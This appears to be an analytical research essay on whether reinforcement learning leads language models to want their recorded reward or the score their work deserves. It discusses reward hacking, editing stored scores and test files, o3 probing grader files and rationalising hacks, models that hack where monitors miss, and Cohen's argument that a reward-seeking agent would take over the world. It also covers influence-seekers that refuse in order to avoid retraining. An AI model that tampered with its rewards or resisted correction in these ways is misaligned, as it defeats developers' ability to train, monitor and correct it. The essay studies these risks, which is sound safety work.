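The danger is that the model may overrate its work. Suppose the record correctly shows 0.6, but the model believes it deserved 0.9. With w at 0.5, control looks worth 0.15 to the model, and it would regard raising the entry as fixing a mistake. It would act much like a model that values the record until the entry reached the score it thinks it deserves. The incentive to change a stored entry exists only if scoring is delayed, because nobody can correct a record that has closed. During grading, the same wish might only lead the model to explain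 its work clearly.

### When the model is unsure which standard counts

Training may not determine which of these standards a model values. Suppose a model puts 90% of the weight on the original rule and 10% on the latest rule. In the date function example, deleting the four failed tests with certainty is worth 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 to it. That is enough to justify an attempt that involves a loss of 0.01, even though the model mostly values a standard under which the deletion gains nothing.

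*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent with a related uncertainty. It wants reward but doesn't know whether reward is simply the number someone types at a keyboard, in which case it should seize the keyboard, or whether a more benign account is true. An ordinary agent that weighs these possibilities would benefit from trying to seize the keyboard, because the result would show which account was right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges each plan by the least favourable account it finds plausible, so it leaves the keyboard alone. Seizing control as an experiment would be less useful to a language model that never sees its score, because rewriting the tests would give it no signal about whether the new score was the one it wanted.

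## The case that training produces a wish for the recorded reward

The main reason to expect a model to come to want its recorded reward is that the weight update uses only that reward. When the recorded reward differs from the score the work deserves, and the model can act on the difference, training strengthens the behaviour that gets more of it.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a hard task. Two solve it and get a 1. Two fail but use a bug to change their stored 0 to a 1. The other six fail and keep their 0. Training then multiplies the probability of each attempt by 1 + 0.5(r − m), where r is the attempt's score and m is the average score. The stored scores average 0.4, so the share of attempts that use the bug rises from 20% to 26%, as does the share of honest solutions. If training used deserved scores, the average would be 0.2 and the share that use the bug would fall to 18%.

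Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the general rule. Let s measure how much of some trait an attempt shows, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies that attempt's probability. If the update doesn't alter the trait score of any given attempt, the average level T of the trait changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. A trait spreads if the update tends to make the attempts that show it more likely. In the example, the trait's covariance is +0.06 with the stored scores and −0.02 with the deserved ones.

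### From an action to influence after training

The equation applies to any trait, including a motive. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris describe how a motive could spread this way. They divide a model's thinking into "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what it does. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for trash when it sees some. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions depend on it.

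A pattern in the model favours an action, the action affects the score, and the score determines how strongly the training algorithm reinforces the action. Reinforcing the action also strengthens the patterns that favoured it, so they have more influence over the model when it is deployed. Mallen and Shlegeris describe this process for simple policy-gradient training, and think the complications in standard algorithms don't change this account.

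One way to predict whether a motive will spread is to ask whether pursuing it leads to reinforcement. For example, a coding agent's reward might be the number of tests it passes plus a score from a grading model. An agent that wants to pass the correct tests gets some of the available reward, but it would get more if it also passed the faulty tests and pleased the grading model. An agent that wants reward has a reason to do all three, and to exploit any other source of reward it discovers.

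A wish for reward also applies to every task. On an unfamiliar kind of task, a model may have no suitable habit but still be able to predict what would score well. Training then strengthens the motives that use these predictions. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn general patterns in text, which help with far more passages than memorising one passage does. A single general motive might also take fewer parameters to represent than a separate motive for each kind of task.

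A model with a long-term goal, such as gaining power, would also have a reason to score well. But Mallen at Redwood Research points out that it must also reason that it should pursue reward only while this serves the goal. If training never requires the model to stop pursuing reward, this extra reasoning may fade, leaving a model that simply pursues reward.

Much of this argument supports a wish to score well in general, rather than a wish for the recorded reward in particular. Passing a faulty test raises both the recorded reward and the deserved score under the original rule. A model that values this deserved score gets the same reinforcement as one that values the recorded reward, except when it could have raised the recorded reward without earning it under the rule. The case for the recorded reward therefore depends on situations like the bug in the example, which are much rarer than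 faulty tests.

### The logged number and the number the update uses

A training system might send one copy of the reward to the learner and write another to a log for developers. The Redwood Research agent that would overwrite the number used for the update cares only about the learner's copy. "Recorded reward" could therefore mean either number, and an agent could want one without the other.

| What happens | Logged number | Number the update uses | Deserved score |
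|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes the tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model fails and edits only the log | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The model fails and overwrites only the learner's copy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The model passes, but a fault corrupts the learner's copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training reinforces the behaviour whenever the learner's copy of the reward is 1. The selection argument therefore supports a wish for the number the update uses. It supports a wish for the logged number only as long as the model can't raise that number without also raising the learner's copy.

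The same reasoning can favour goals other than reward. The update depends on an attempt's advantage, which was about 1.73 for each of the two successes in the earlier group of eight. If one successful attempt could make the other fail, its own advantage would rise to about 2.65, although its stored reward would still be 1. Mallen's list of possible outcomes includes agents that want a high reward relative to other attempts.

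Many algorithms also limit how far one update can change the probability of an action, usually to about 20%. Past that limit, extra reward brings no extra reinforcement. Mallen suggests that an agent directly seeking influence over the model's future behaviour could then do better than one seeking reward.

Developers' tests could favour such an *influence-seeker* too. Developers might credibly offer a model maximum reward for doing something harmful, planning to retrain any model that accepts. A reward-seeker would accept, while an influence-seeker would refuse to avoid being retrained. Mallen concludes that reward-seekers have no special advantage over other agents with goals close to selection, and calls a wish for the literal reward variable "somewhat plausible but not determined".

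### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

The selection argument concerns which motives training strengthens, whatever the agent believes about its reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne make a different argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Their agent observes its reward while acting and tries to work out what determines it.

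Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He uses the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn to make the world better.

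The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The *distal* hypothesis is that its reward is the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that its reward is the number the camera sees. Both fit the past equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. But the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then match the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis.

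A simple calculation shows why the agent might test which hypothesis is true. Suppose it thinks the two are equally likely and expects a reward of 0.6 per round from honest work under either. Controlling the camera would bring 1 per round if the proximal hypothesis is true and 0 if the distal one is. Without a test, control is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent sticks to honest work. If it tests first, it can choose the better course and expect 0.8 per round. Over 100 later rounds, the test gains it 20 units of reward, far more than the 0.6 it would lose if the test took a whole round. With only two rounds left, the gain is 0.4, so a test that took a whole round wouldn't be worthwhile.

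The number on the box stands for the deserved score, and the number the camera sees stands for the recorded reward. After the test, the agent does best by controlling what the camera sees and stopping anyone from interfering. Cohen thinks a sufficiently capable agent would therefore take over the world if it could, since even a tiny risk to its future reward would be worth reducing. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

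Cohen lists six assumptions in the interview. The right-hand column below covers how each would apply to a language model that never observes its reward.

| Assumption | A language model that never sees its reward |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Plausible for a capable model that has read about reinforcement learning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | May hold, but then the model has no reason to run a test whose result it can't see |
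| The distal hypothesis doesn't start out far more plausible than the proximal one | Unclear |
| Experiments cost the agent little | A test may be cheap, but it gives the model no answer |
| Some available course of action would let the agent take over | Depends on the model's access to computers and people |
| A sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker opponents if winning is possible | Depends on the model's abilities |

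The last two assumptions concern whether the agent can succeed, so they don't help decide which reward it wants. The third can fail even for an agent that sees its reward. Cohen's example is a chess program, for which "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that runs a chess game. But a model that already has to understand computers for its work needs little extra complexity to represent the proximal hypothesis.

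Developers might try to make the proximal hypothesis less plausible. One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, in which its reward is what the camera sees unless the developers have cancelled it. He thought that enough such additions might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and wanted researchers to look into it. Developers of a coding model could similarly discard attempts in which the model tampered with its score.

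The argument fails for a language model mainly because the model could not learn from the experiment. It could cover the camera, but it would never find out what reward it received, so even a slight downside would be reason enough not to run the test. Short episodes also weaken the argument, because a test takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about.

A language model might not need the experiment, because it can read in textbooks that weight updates use a stored number. In the calculation above, an agent more than 60% confident in the proximal hypothesis would seek control without testing anything. But Cohen's agent is already trying to maximise reward, whatever reward turns out to be, so a belief about its source immediately changes what the agent does. A language model can know exactly how its weights change without wishing to affect the number.

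Cohen treats "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" as the same claim, provided the agent is fully convinced. He would probably say that a model that knows about the stored number but cares only about good work has a very strong built-in bias toward the distal hypothesis. Training might produce that bias, and a model that never sees evidence against it would have no reason to lose it.

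Language models observe some signs of how they are doing, such as test results in the sandbox or a user's praise. Cohen considers an assistant that treats "perfect, that's great" as evidence about its goal, and so could want to interfere with what its microphone picks up. By the same reasoning, a coding model could want to interfere with the test output it sees while it works. An agent that wanted only to see passing tests would not care about a database entry it never reads.

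Training could still produce a similar result even if the model runs no experiments. If some attempts happen to raise the stored number, the update strengthens whatever led to them, although the model never learns why. The selection argument applies here too, but only if such attempts occur. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, many current models probably finish training without learning some forms of reward hacking that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. The strength of the argument depends on how often a model gets a usable chance during training to raise the number without earning it.

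### Whether the model has to represent the record

The main objection to the selection argument is that behaviour that raises the stored number doesn't show that the model has any idea of the number, because a model can learn good actions without thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of how reward-seeking might emerge, gives the extreme case of a model that memorises a table of good actions for every training environment.

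The Price equation also supports this objection, because a trait can spread by correlating with reward even if it doesn't cause any. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint suggesting an answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. This behaviour doesn't reveal a motive, since a reward-seeker that was bad at arithmetic might also have followed the hints.

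A wish to do good work could spread in the same way, because good work usually earns a high recorded reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that all the motives that do best under selection lead to the same behaviour in training. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the research group Geodesic, adds that the strategies a model happens to try early can determine which solution it learns. Two models trained with the same rewards could therefore end up with different motives.

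Cohen replies in the same Hear This Idea interview that an agent that isn't trying to maximise reward is unlikely to do it far better than any person could. He accepts that a narrow system might manage it through habits. But an agent that has to work out its goal in one unfamiliar setting after another needs some way to tell what counts as success, and he thinks this amounts to pursuing reward.

*Physics of RL* offers a more precise version of this reply. In its model, each attempt either reasons about how it will be graded or relies on task-specific skills. Both approaches can reach a perfect score. Each improves faster the more the model uses it, and some of the improvement carries over to other environments. Reasoning about grading can start out rare and still come to dominate if it has an initial advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills. The rarer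 it is at the start, the more varied the training has to be.

These are strong assumptions. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does nothing to improve attempts in which the AI does think about it. But an AI that works out exactly how the tests will grade its code still has to write the code. One reader of the post objected that if reward-seeking depends on the specific skills in this way, developing those skills further might be a better use of the AI's capacity. The result also doesn't favour the record over the deserved score. When asked, the author declined to say whether such an AI would think about what the grader wants, what will update its weights or what number sits in a particular memory location.

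Human evolution seems to count against the reply. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, but most people don't make that their goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on what actually happens. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could generate imagined situations and correct the agent's behaviour in those too. This would favour an agent that wants the recorded reward only if the imagined situations included some where the agent could raise that reward without earning it.

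A model might also keep earning high recorded reward in new situations without ever representing the record. Habits that have produced high stored numbers across thousands of varied tasks may well do so on the next one. This is most convincing when the new opportunity resembles those in training, such as a familiar bug in another test suite. Gaining control of a score that developers will revise months later is much less familiar, and the model would have to plan around a number it never sees. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* draws a similar contrast between a capable reward-seeker, which would look for creative new ways to get what it wants, and a model with a collection of motives tuned to its training tasks, which probably wouldn't pursue highly unfamiliar strategies. The danger from delayed scoring therefore depends more than ordinary reward hacking does on whether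 the model has a goal that refers to the record.

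## The case that training produces a wish for the deserved score

The case for expecting a wish for the deserved score begins with what a language model can observe in training. The model finds out almost nothing about the reward recorded for its work, but it can usually work out how a grader will judge that work. The prompt may state the criteria, the visible tests give clues about what the hidden ones check, and the model has read a great deal about how people assess code and essays.

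### What pays during training

Suppose a model can spend some of its thinking on what a grader would approve. This raises its score by 0.1 in 90% of episodes and makes no difference in the rest, so the average gain is 0.09. It could instead think about how the training system stores scores. That raises the score by 0.5 in one episode in a thousand, when a bug leaves the database open, and lowers it by 0.01 in all the others because the model has less time for the work. The average loss is about 0.0095. Training therefore strengthens the habit of thinking about approval and weakens the habit of thinking about storage. With these numbers, usable bugs would have to turn up in more than about 2% of episodes before thinking about storage raised the average score.

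The result depends on the loss of 0.01. A model that thinks about storage only when it notices a way to access it, such as a database password left in a file, would avoid that loss in ordinary episodes. Training would then do nothing to remove the habit, but it would also give the model very little practice at it.

OpenAI's o3 model provides some evidence that thinking about approval helps a model get reward. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies "metagaming", or reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. According to OpenAI's published account, such reasoning increased over some of o3's capabilities-focused training, in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that in almost all environments the model seemed to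 reason about something like the grader or the reward, and that whether the scenario was real didn't seem particularly salient to it.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical discussion of the transcripts, includes a statement from the researchers that metagaming is "convergently useful" and that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same training. If so, metagaming presumably increased reward mostly by helping the model give graders acceptable work. Alternatively, it might have brought no benefit and spread only because it accompanied good work, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

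*Demand characteristics* (2026) explains how the habit could start without any wish for reward. In psychology, demand characteristics are cues that let people in an experiment guess its purpose and change their behaviour to match. The essay opens with a partly invented story about a student who plays a guard in a prison experiment. He guesses that the researchers want to see cruelty, hears their excitement when he is cruel, and becomes crueller over the next few days. He needs to know what the researchers are looking for, but where they keep their notes doesn't matter to him.

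A language model starts reinforcement learning having read about graders, reward models and safety tests. The essay argues that this knowledge gives it no drive toward reward, just as nobody would seek out an action merely because they had heard it produces a strong reinforcement signal in the brain. But a model that guesses the grading criteria scores better, so training reinforces the guessing. In one experimental version of o3, the share of attempts with explicit reasoning about evaluation rose from 2.0% early in training to 20.6% later.

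The same model also searched for files called "grader" or "evaluate" and tried to open what it called a hidden evaluation harness. It may only have wanted to know the criteria, since a grading script is the most exact statement of them. The essay concedes that attempts to hack the script or modify evaluation files are harder to interpret.

Attempts to change the scoring rule aren't rare, as the test-editing by Huawei's coding agents showed. A model can often reach the rule even when it can't reach the stored score, and if an edited test lets bad work pass, the model gets the same reinforcement as it would for good work. The argument from what a model can observe therefore counts strongly against a wish for the stored number, but much less against a wish to do well under the latest rule.

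### Why reasoning about the record might fade

To decide what work to produce, a model that wants its recorded reward has to reason that the record will contain the grader's verdict, that the verdict will depend on the criteria, and that the criteria call for a certain kind of work. The link between the verdict and the record is the same in nearly every training episode, so thinking about it almost never changes what the model does. A model that wants only to meet the criteria can skip that step and score just as well.

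Reasoning about the record could therefore fade. Mallen at Redwood Research thinks a schemer's reasoning about when to pursue reward might fade in the same way when it goes unused. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that reinforcement learning might favour motives that take less reasoning, because a model can act on them faster.

This process is less likely to remove the criteria and leave a model that simply wants to write good code, because the criteria vary from task to task. One test suite contains a faulty test, for example, and one grading model gives higher scores to long explanations. A model that stopped considering what each grader checks would lose points, while a model that stopped thinking about the record would lose almost none. Training might therefore produce a motive to do well by the grader's criteria, provided that it includes enough different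 graders. With only a handful, as Mallen and Shlegeris point out, a model could get the maximum reward by having a separate motive for each.

The pressure to drop the record as a goal may also be quite weak. Mallen notes, while discussing another goal close to reward, that a model can cache most of the reasoning it needs instead of repeating it for each action. A model that had already concluded that good verdicts lead to good records could keep that belief with almost no extra computation. It would then reason mostly about the criteria, like a model whose only goal is to meet them, even though its goal was still the record.

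### The student and the gradebook

Woodruff and Mallen at Redwood Research acknowledge that a score with no physical location may seem an unnatural thing to want, but they point out that some students want good grades in this way. They have drafted a passage for a model's guidelines that would help instil such a motive on purpose. According to the draft, the grade a student has really earned is the one the work merits under the rubric, "even if the gradebook is lost". An essay that meets every requirement for an A has earned an A even if the teacher records a C by mistake or loses the gradebook.

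The analogy shows that a wish for the deserved score is coherent and that some people have it. The student can act on that wish without ever seeing a record by checking the essay against the rubric, and a model can check its code against the task in the same way.

It doesn't show that the motive is common, even among students. Many care about the transcript because universities and employers read it and never see the essay. A student who needs an A to get into medical school will take little comfort from deserving one she didn't get. She would complain about a C that should have been an A, but might keep quiet about a mistake in her favor.

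A model resembles a student who worries about their transcript if something it cares about depends on the recorded reward. The weight update depends on that record, so a model that wants to keep its present goals or gain influence has a reason to care about it. But students learn what transcripts do partly through report cards and rejection letters, while the model receives no report card and doesn't remember the episode after the update. It could still have picked up the attitude from reading about such students.

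The draft also compares the motive to hunger, which natural selection produced and which stops driving a person's behaviour after a meal. Woodruff and Mallen mention some limits of this comparison, such as that people cure meat to eat later, while the model should care only about its current task. Another limit is that someone who deserved a meal but didn't get one is still hungry, so a motive that worked like hunger would be a wish for the reward itself.

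### Ready-made ideas of doing well

Human writing already contains the idea of deserving a score, since people often write about doing well, passing exams and getting fair marks. When people complain that an examiner marked a paper unfairly, they are saying that it deserved a different mark. A model that can follow such complaints already distinguishes the deserved score from the recorded one. Woodruff and Mallen quote the AI company Anthropic's remark that models "may draw from human concepts by default". They suggest using analogies because a model can then build a motive from ideas it already has.

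Human writing also describes forged transcripts, bribed referees and the reward variables in reinforcement learning code, so it supplies ideas for both goals. The deserved score may have an advantage because exam advice, marking schemes and code reviews look much more like the model's own tasks and mostly discuss how to produce good work. Mallen and Shlegeris think that what a model learned from text still substantially influences its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but they expect this influence to shrink as developers train models harder.

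A model might not need a precise idea of the deserved score to want it. Mallen describes a reward-seeker that wants the exact number used for the update, but also allows for a "broader and messier" kind that pursues "a heuristic sense of scoring well on the task". Such a model could have a rough idea of what a strong answer looks like and what graders tend to penalise, without any view about databases or which version of a rule counts. Mallen expects the boundaries between his types to be blurry in practice and doubts that real models will have clear-cut versions of any of them, so the looser motive may be more realistic.

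The goal of "scoring well" is loose, which makes it hard to predict what a model with that goal would do if it could edit its recorded score. Training almost never requires the model to decide whether a broken function has "scored well" once its score has been changed to 1. The model might decide that it hasn't, because the code doesn't work, or that it has, because the recorded score is now high. Mallen applies the same risk analysis to this looser reward-seeker as to the strict one.

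### When the model believes the user wants whatever scores well

A model might also pursue good scores because it has the wrong idea of what people want. Suppose a model that wants to help gets a low score because it declines to hardcode the answer that a faulty test expects. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that the update might leave the wish to help intact and make the model believe that the developers wanted hardcoding, rather than make it want to hardcode answers. Either change would raise its score on similar tasks.

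Mallen describes a model that many such changes could produce. It thinks of itself as a helpful assistant that follows instructions as intended, but training has convinced it that the user wants whatever earns reward. It mostly behaves like a reward-seeker, though Mallen thinks it might behave better if someone convinced it that the user didn't want the rewarded behaviour.

This model treats a score as evidence of what the user wants. It wouldn't expect changing the score afterwards to give the user more of what they want, unless it thinks the user wants the high number itself. The early exit from the sublist task shows how this motive differs from the others.

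| What the model values | The user explains that they don't want the early exit, but the tests still accept it | The model can change a failed score after finishing |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded reward | Still has a reason to use the exit | Has a reason to change it |
| The deserved score under the original rule | Still has a reason to use the exit | Gains nothing |
| A loose sense of scoring well | Probably still has a reason to use the exit | Unclear |
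| What the user wants, which it takes to be whatever earns reward | Has a reason to write a working function, if it believes the user | Gains nothing, unless it thinks the user wants a high number |

Woodruff and Mallen see signs of this kind of mistaken belief in current models. They cite transcripts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which o3 rationalised its reward hacking as following the user's intent. They worry that prompts are less effective at controlling a model that misclassifies its own behaviour, and that such a model could respond unpredictably once it understood its score-seeking better. It might go back to helping the user, or it might conclude that it had wanted the score all along.

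### If the model gains access to its record

The main objection is that the model may have come to want the deserved score only because it nearly always matched the recorded one. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* explains that reinforcement learning has essentially no way to distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour, because it responds only to observed outcomes. Training may therefore never have favoured wanting the deserved score over wanting the recorded one. A model that seems to care about good work could start pursuing the recorded score as soon as it can edit the record.

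If the model gains access to the reward process while training continues, and its edits change the reward used in the update, training will reinforce the editing whatever the model wanted before. If it gains access after the last update, only its own thinking can change its goal. Mallen thinks the results of that thinking are hard to predict because concepts like reward apply poorly in many unfamiliar situations, and he asks how an AI would interpret having full control of the reward process.

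One reply is that an idea the model learned from the work itself need not change. The March function, for example, passes six of its ten tests. While writing it, the model estimates from the code how well the function will do. This estimate is e(w), where w is the task and the work. The contents of the database aren't part of w, because the model never saw them in training. If the model later finds a way to store a 1, the function hasn't changed, so e(w) is still 0.6, and editing the record achieves nothing by this measure.

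But the model might instead have learned to predict the number the training system will store, using everything it knows. During training this prediction matches e(w), because the quality of the work is practically the only thing the model can use to change the number. When the model gains access to the record, the prediction for the plan of submitting the function and then editing the record rises to 1. A model that chooses plans by the predicted number would edit the record, while one that chooses them by e(w) would leave it alone, even though the two would have behaved identically in training.

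Experience with simpler agents suggests that a learned goal can stay the same when the reward moves. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. *Reward Function Design* describes a mechanism that could produce this kind of result in "actor-critic" systems, which learn an estimate of future reward. Such a system generally judges its far-sighted plans by that estimate rather than by the true reward function. Training brings the estimate close to the true reward function, but they diverge in unfamiliar situations.

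This evidence only partly supports the reply. The agent that ran right kept its goal, but that goal was neither the reward nor what the designers intended, so a coding model might likewise keep a goal other than merit. Many language models are also trained without a learned estimate of this kind. Huawei's system, for example, compares several attempts at the same task instead. And a capable language model understands databases, so it can predict the effect of an edit, which a small game-playing agent can't.

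A wish for the deserved score may also be more stable when nobody is recording a score. In Redwood Research's later essay on the risks of reward-seekers, Mallen writes that a reward-seeker that receives striking evidence that there is no reward may have no clear idea what to pursue, and may start to reflect on its goals with unpredictable results. A model that values the deserved score would have less need to reconsider its goals, because its work still meets or falls short of a standard when nobody scores it.

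Even so, the model might keep some interest in the record, which would matter more the longer the record stays open. In the first example of an attempt to control later scoring, a model with mixed motives would make the attempt only if it put more than half its weight on the record. If the record were certain to stay open, any weight above 5% would be enough.

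## What in training could favour one target over the other

Training might not determine whether a model's goal is the recorded reward or the deserved score. It might even leave the model with no general goal about scores, only ways of working that happened to score well.

### Training that settles neither

A well-known argument for this view starts from what a weight update does. Suppose a coding model notices that a loop runs one step too far, fixes it and gets a reward of 1. The update makes the model more likely to read error messages closely and to check where loops end. It strengthens the model's thinking about code, and nothing in it requires the model to start thinking about reward.

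Suppose the model learns that its updates depend on a stored number that it could edit. It can predict that an edit would make it more likely to edit again, but this gives it a reason to edit only if it already wants such an update. If it cares about working code, it has a reason to leave the number alone, because repeated edits would make it care less about code. It might still want to guard the number so that nobody else could change its goals, but then it would want control over its training rather than a high score.

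This argument works better for an agent that starts with random weights than for a language model. An untrained agent in a maze has no concept of reward, so an update has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. A language model already has the concept, so an update can strengthen any thoughts about graders that accompany good work. Whether the model comes to want reward therefore depends largely on what it is thinking about when it succeeds.

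A model could also finish training with a large collection of narrow habits. It might skip slow tests in one kind of repository and write long explanations whenever a grading model seems likely to read them. Woodruff and Mallen at Redwood Research call a hack "reflexive" when a situation triggers it directly, without any aim of scoring well. It makes little sense to ask whether a model made of such habits wants the recorded reward or the deserved score. If it could edit its old scores, it would probably do so only if the situation looked like one where editing a file had earned reward before. Some models may not come to want reward at all. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no shift toward reward-seeking after reinforcement learning in Olmo 3, an open model.

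Training might also leave the question open, so that a reward-seeker has to work out what it wants when it later finds that it can expect no reward. Mallen at Redwood Research suggests that it might act as though it could still be in training, or fall back on other drives. It might also notice that its answer will largely determine what happens next, and start to reflect on what to pursue.

Copies of one model could presumably settle on different goals. Mallen expects a copy with an ambitious long-term goal to have an advantage, because it has much more reason to recruit other copies through shared notes or message channels than a copy that wants the current reward.

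Delayed scoring might affect this reflection. If developers may still rescore the model's work, the model has a number to pursue even when no update is imminent. A model trying to keep "seeking reward" could easily settle on the final recorded value. This is speculative, but a model could come to want the recorded reward in this way even if training never favoured that goal over the deserved score.

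### When training can tell the two apart

Training can favour one target because of what it makes the model do only if the recorded reward differs from the deserved score in a way the model can foresee or cause. In principle, even rare differences are enough, as long as they aren't random.

Suppose a model's honest work passes 60% of the time, and two faults each affect 1 episode in 10,000. The first is a random storage error that flips the score from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. The second leaves the score file writable, and the model can see that it is. The table compares a model that always submits its work and leaves the file alone with one that writes a 1 whenever it can.

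| Fault in 1 of 10,000 episodes | Average recorded reward, leaving the file alone | Average recorded reward, editing when possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random storage error | 0.59998 | 0.59998 |
| Writable score file | 0.60000 | 0.60004 |

Storage errors lower both models' average reward equally. They also shrink the gap in average reward between passing and failing work from 1 to 0.9998, but good work still gets more reward than bad work, and neither model could have done anything about the errors. With the writable file, a difference in the models' behaviour leads to a difference in reward, so training can favour one model over the other.

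Random storage errors don't correlate with either motive. Hitchhiking is an exception to the condition above, because a desire for the recorded reward could spread without any writable file if it happened to accompany good work. In a small simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait absent from the reward function spread when it accompanied better actions and declined when it accompanied worse ones.

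Editing gains only 0.00004 in reward on average. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an equation for how fast a behaviour spreads. The log-odds of the behaviour grow in proportion to its reward advantage over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of attempts. Here the standard deviation is about 0.49, so editing has an average advantage of about 0.00008 standard deviations. A behaviour with an advantage of one standard deviation would spread about 12,000 times as fast.

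However, this average combines uneven updates. Most groups of attempts provide no training signal about editing, and a few provide a strong one. If eight attempts at a hard task all have a writable file, and one edits it while the other seven fail, the attempt that edited the file gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone success and the largest possible in a group of eight.

The model also has to try editing the file when it can. In a million episodes, about 100 would have a writable file. If the model edits the file in 1% of those, the run would contain about one edit, and could easily contain none. If it edits the file in half of them, there would be about 50. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* emphasises that training depends on what the model tries, because the reward function can evaluate only the motives that the model acts on.

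Developers may be able to estimate some of this in advance. For *Beam*, the developers fitted one constant to a single run and took their other measurements before reinforcement learning began. Their equation predicted whether particular misbehaviours would increase or decrease under different reward functions. Applying it to the editing of score files would require enough attempts to measure how often the model edits them, which is difficult because it does so rarely.

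If an AI successfully edits its score file during training, the update would strengthen a wish for a high recorded reward, but it would equally strengthen a habit of writing to any file called "score", or a plan to gain influence by scoring well. The update would disfavour only motives that would have left the file alone, such as a wish for the score deserved under the original rule.

Training has no equally direct way to favour the deserved score, because updates use the recorded score even when the two differ. It can favour a wish for the deserved score only through the drawbacks of pursuing the recorded one, such as time spent looking for files or failed attempts to change them. Suppose that 10,000 episodes contain one real score file the model can edit and ten decoys that the training system ignores, and that editing any of them takes up the whole episode. A model that edits them all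 gains 0.4 once and loses 0.6 ten times, for a net loss of 5.6, so training would weaken its habit of editing. But a model that wanted the recorded score and had worked out these odds would leave all the files alone and lose nothing. Such drawbacks therefore remove clumsy attempts to raise the recorded score more reliably than they remove the wish for it.

### Access to scoring files

Which target training favours depends on what the model can access. Permission to read a grading script favours neither, because knowing the criteria helps a model both earn a high score and get one recorded. Permission to edit the tests favours both the recorded reward and the deserved score under the latest rule. Only permission to change the number the training update uses favours the recorded reward over all three versions of the deserved score.

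Models do learn to use this last kind of access. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments with small loopholes, including one with an exposed score field that language models learned to manipulate. Across the four environments, some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove once learned. In some cases, the ordinary performance score held steady or improved as the shortcut became more common. A developer who discovers a writable score file halfway through a run may therefore need to do more than block access to it.

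A related worry is that a model might learn from milder hacks and then edit its reward at the first opportunity. Anthropic tested this in an early study by training models on a series of environments and then giving them access to their own reward. If models move easily from milder hacks to editing their reward, the number of writable files in training matters less than the arithmetic above implies, because a model could already be inclined to edit the first one it encounters.

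### Penalties for detected tampering

A penalty for detected edits makes editing less attractive, but whether training weakens editing depends on how much reward honest work would earn on the same task. Suppose an edit earns 1 if it goes undetected and −1 if the developers detect it, and they detect 30% of edits. Editing then earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so training weakens it on a task where honest work would earn 0.6 but strengthens it on a harder task where honest work would earn 0.2.

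A model that wants the record and can judge both its chances and the difficulty of the task does best under this scheme. It beats a model that always edits and slightly beats one that never edits. Unreliable penalties can therefore favour a model that wants the record but edits more selectively, which developers will find harder to notice. Very reliable penalties would make editing a losing choice on every task. Both targets would then lead to the same behaviour, and training would again favour neither.

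Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the hacks a monitor catches can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, then delete those parameters after training. In their experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could prevent even hacks that the monitor had missed.

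### Late regrading

Late regrading lets developers punish tampering that the first grader missed, but it may not undo the first update. In the earlier example of ten attempts at a hard task, 20% used a bug to fake a pass, and training on the stored scores raised that share to 26%.

If the developers find the bug a month later, correct the two false scores and train once more with the same update rule, the share falls to about 23%, still higher than before training. A further corrective update would bring it down to about 19%. If they had waited for the corrected scores before training, one update would have reduced it to 18%. So training on first estimates and correcting them later can leave tampering stronger than it was before training, even when the developers eventually catch every case. They could avoid this by going back to the weights from before the first update, but they would lose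 whatever else the model had learned since.

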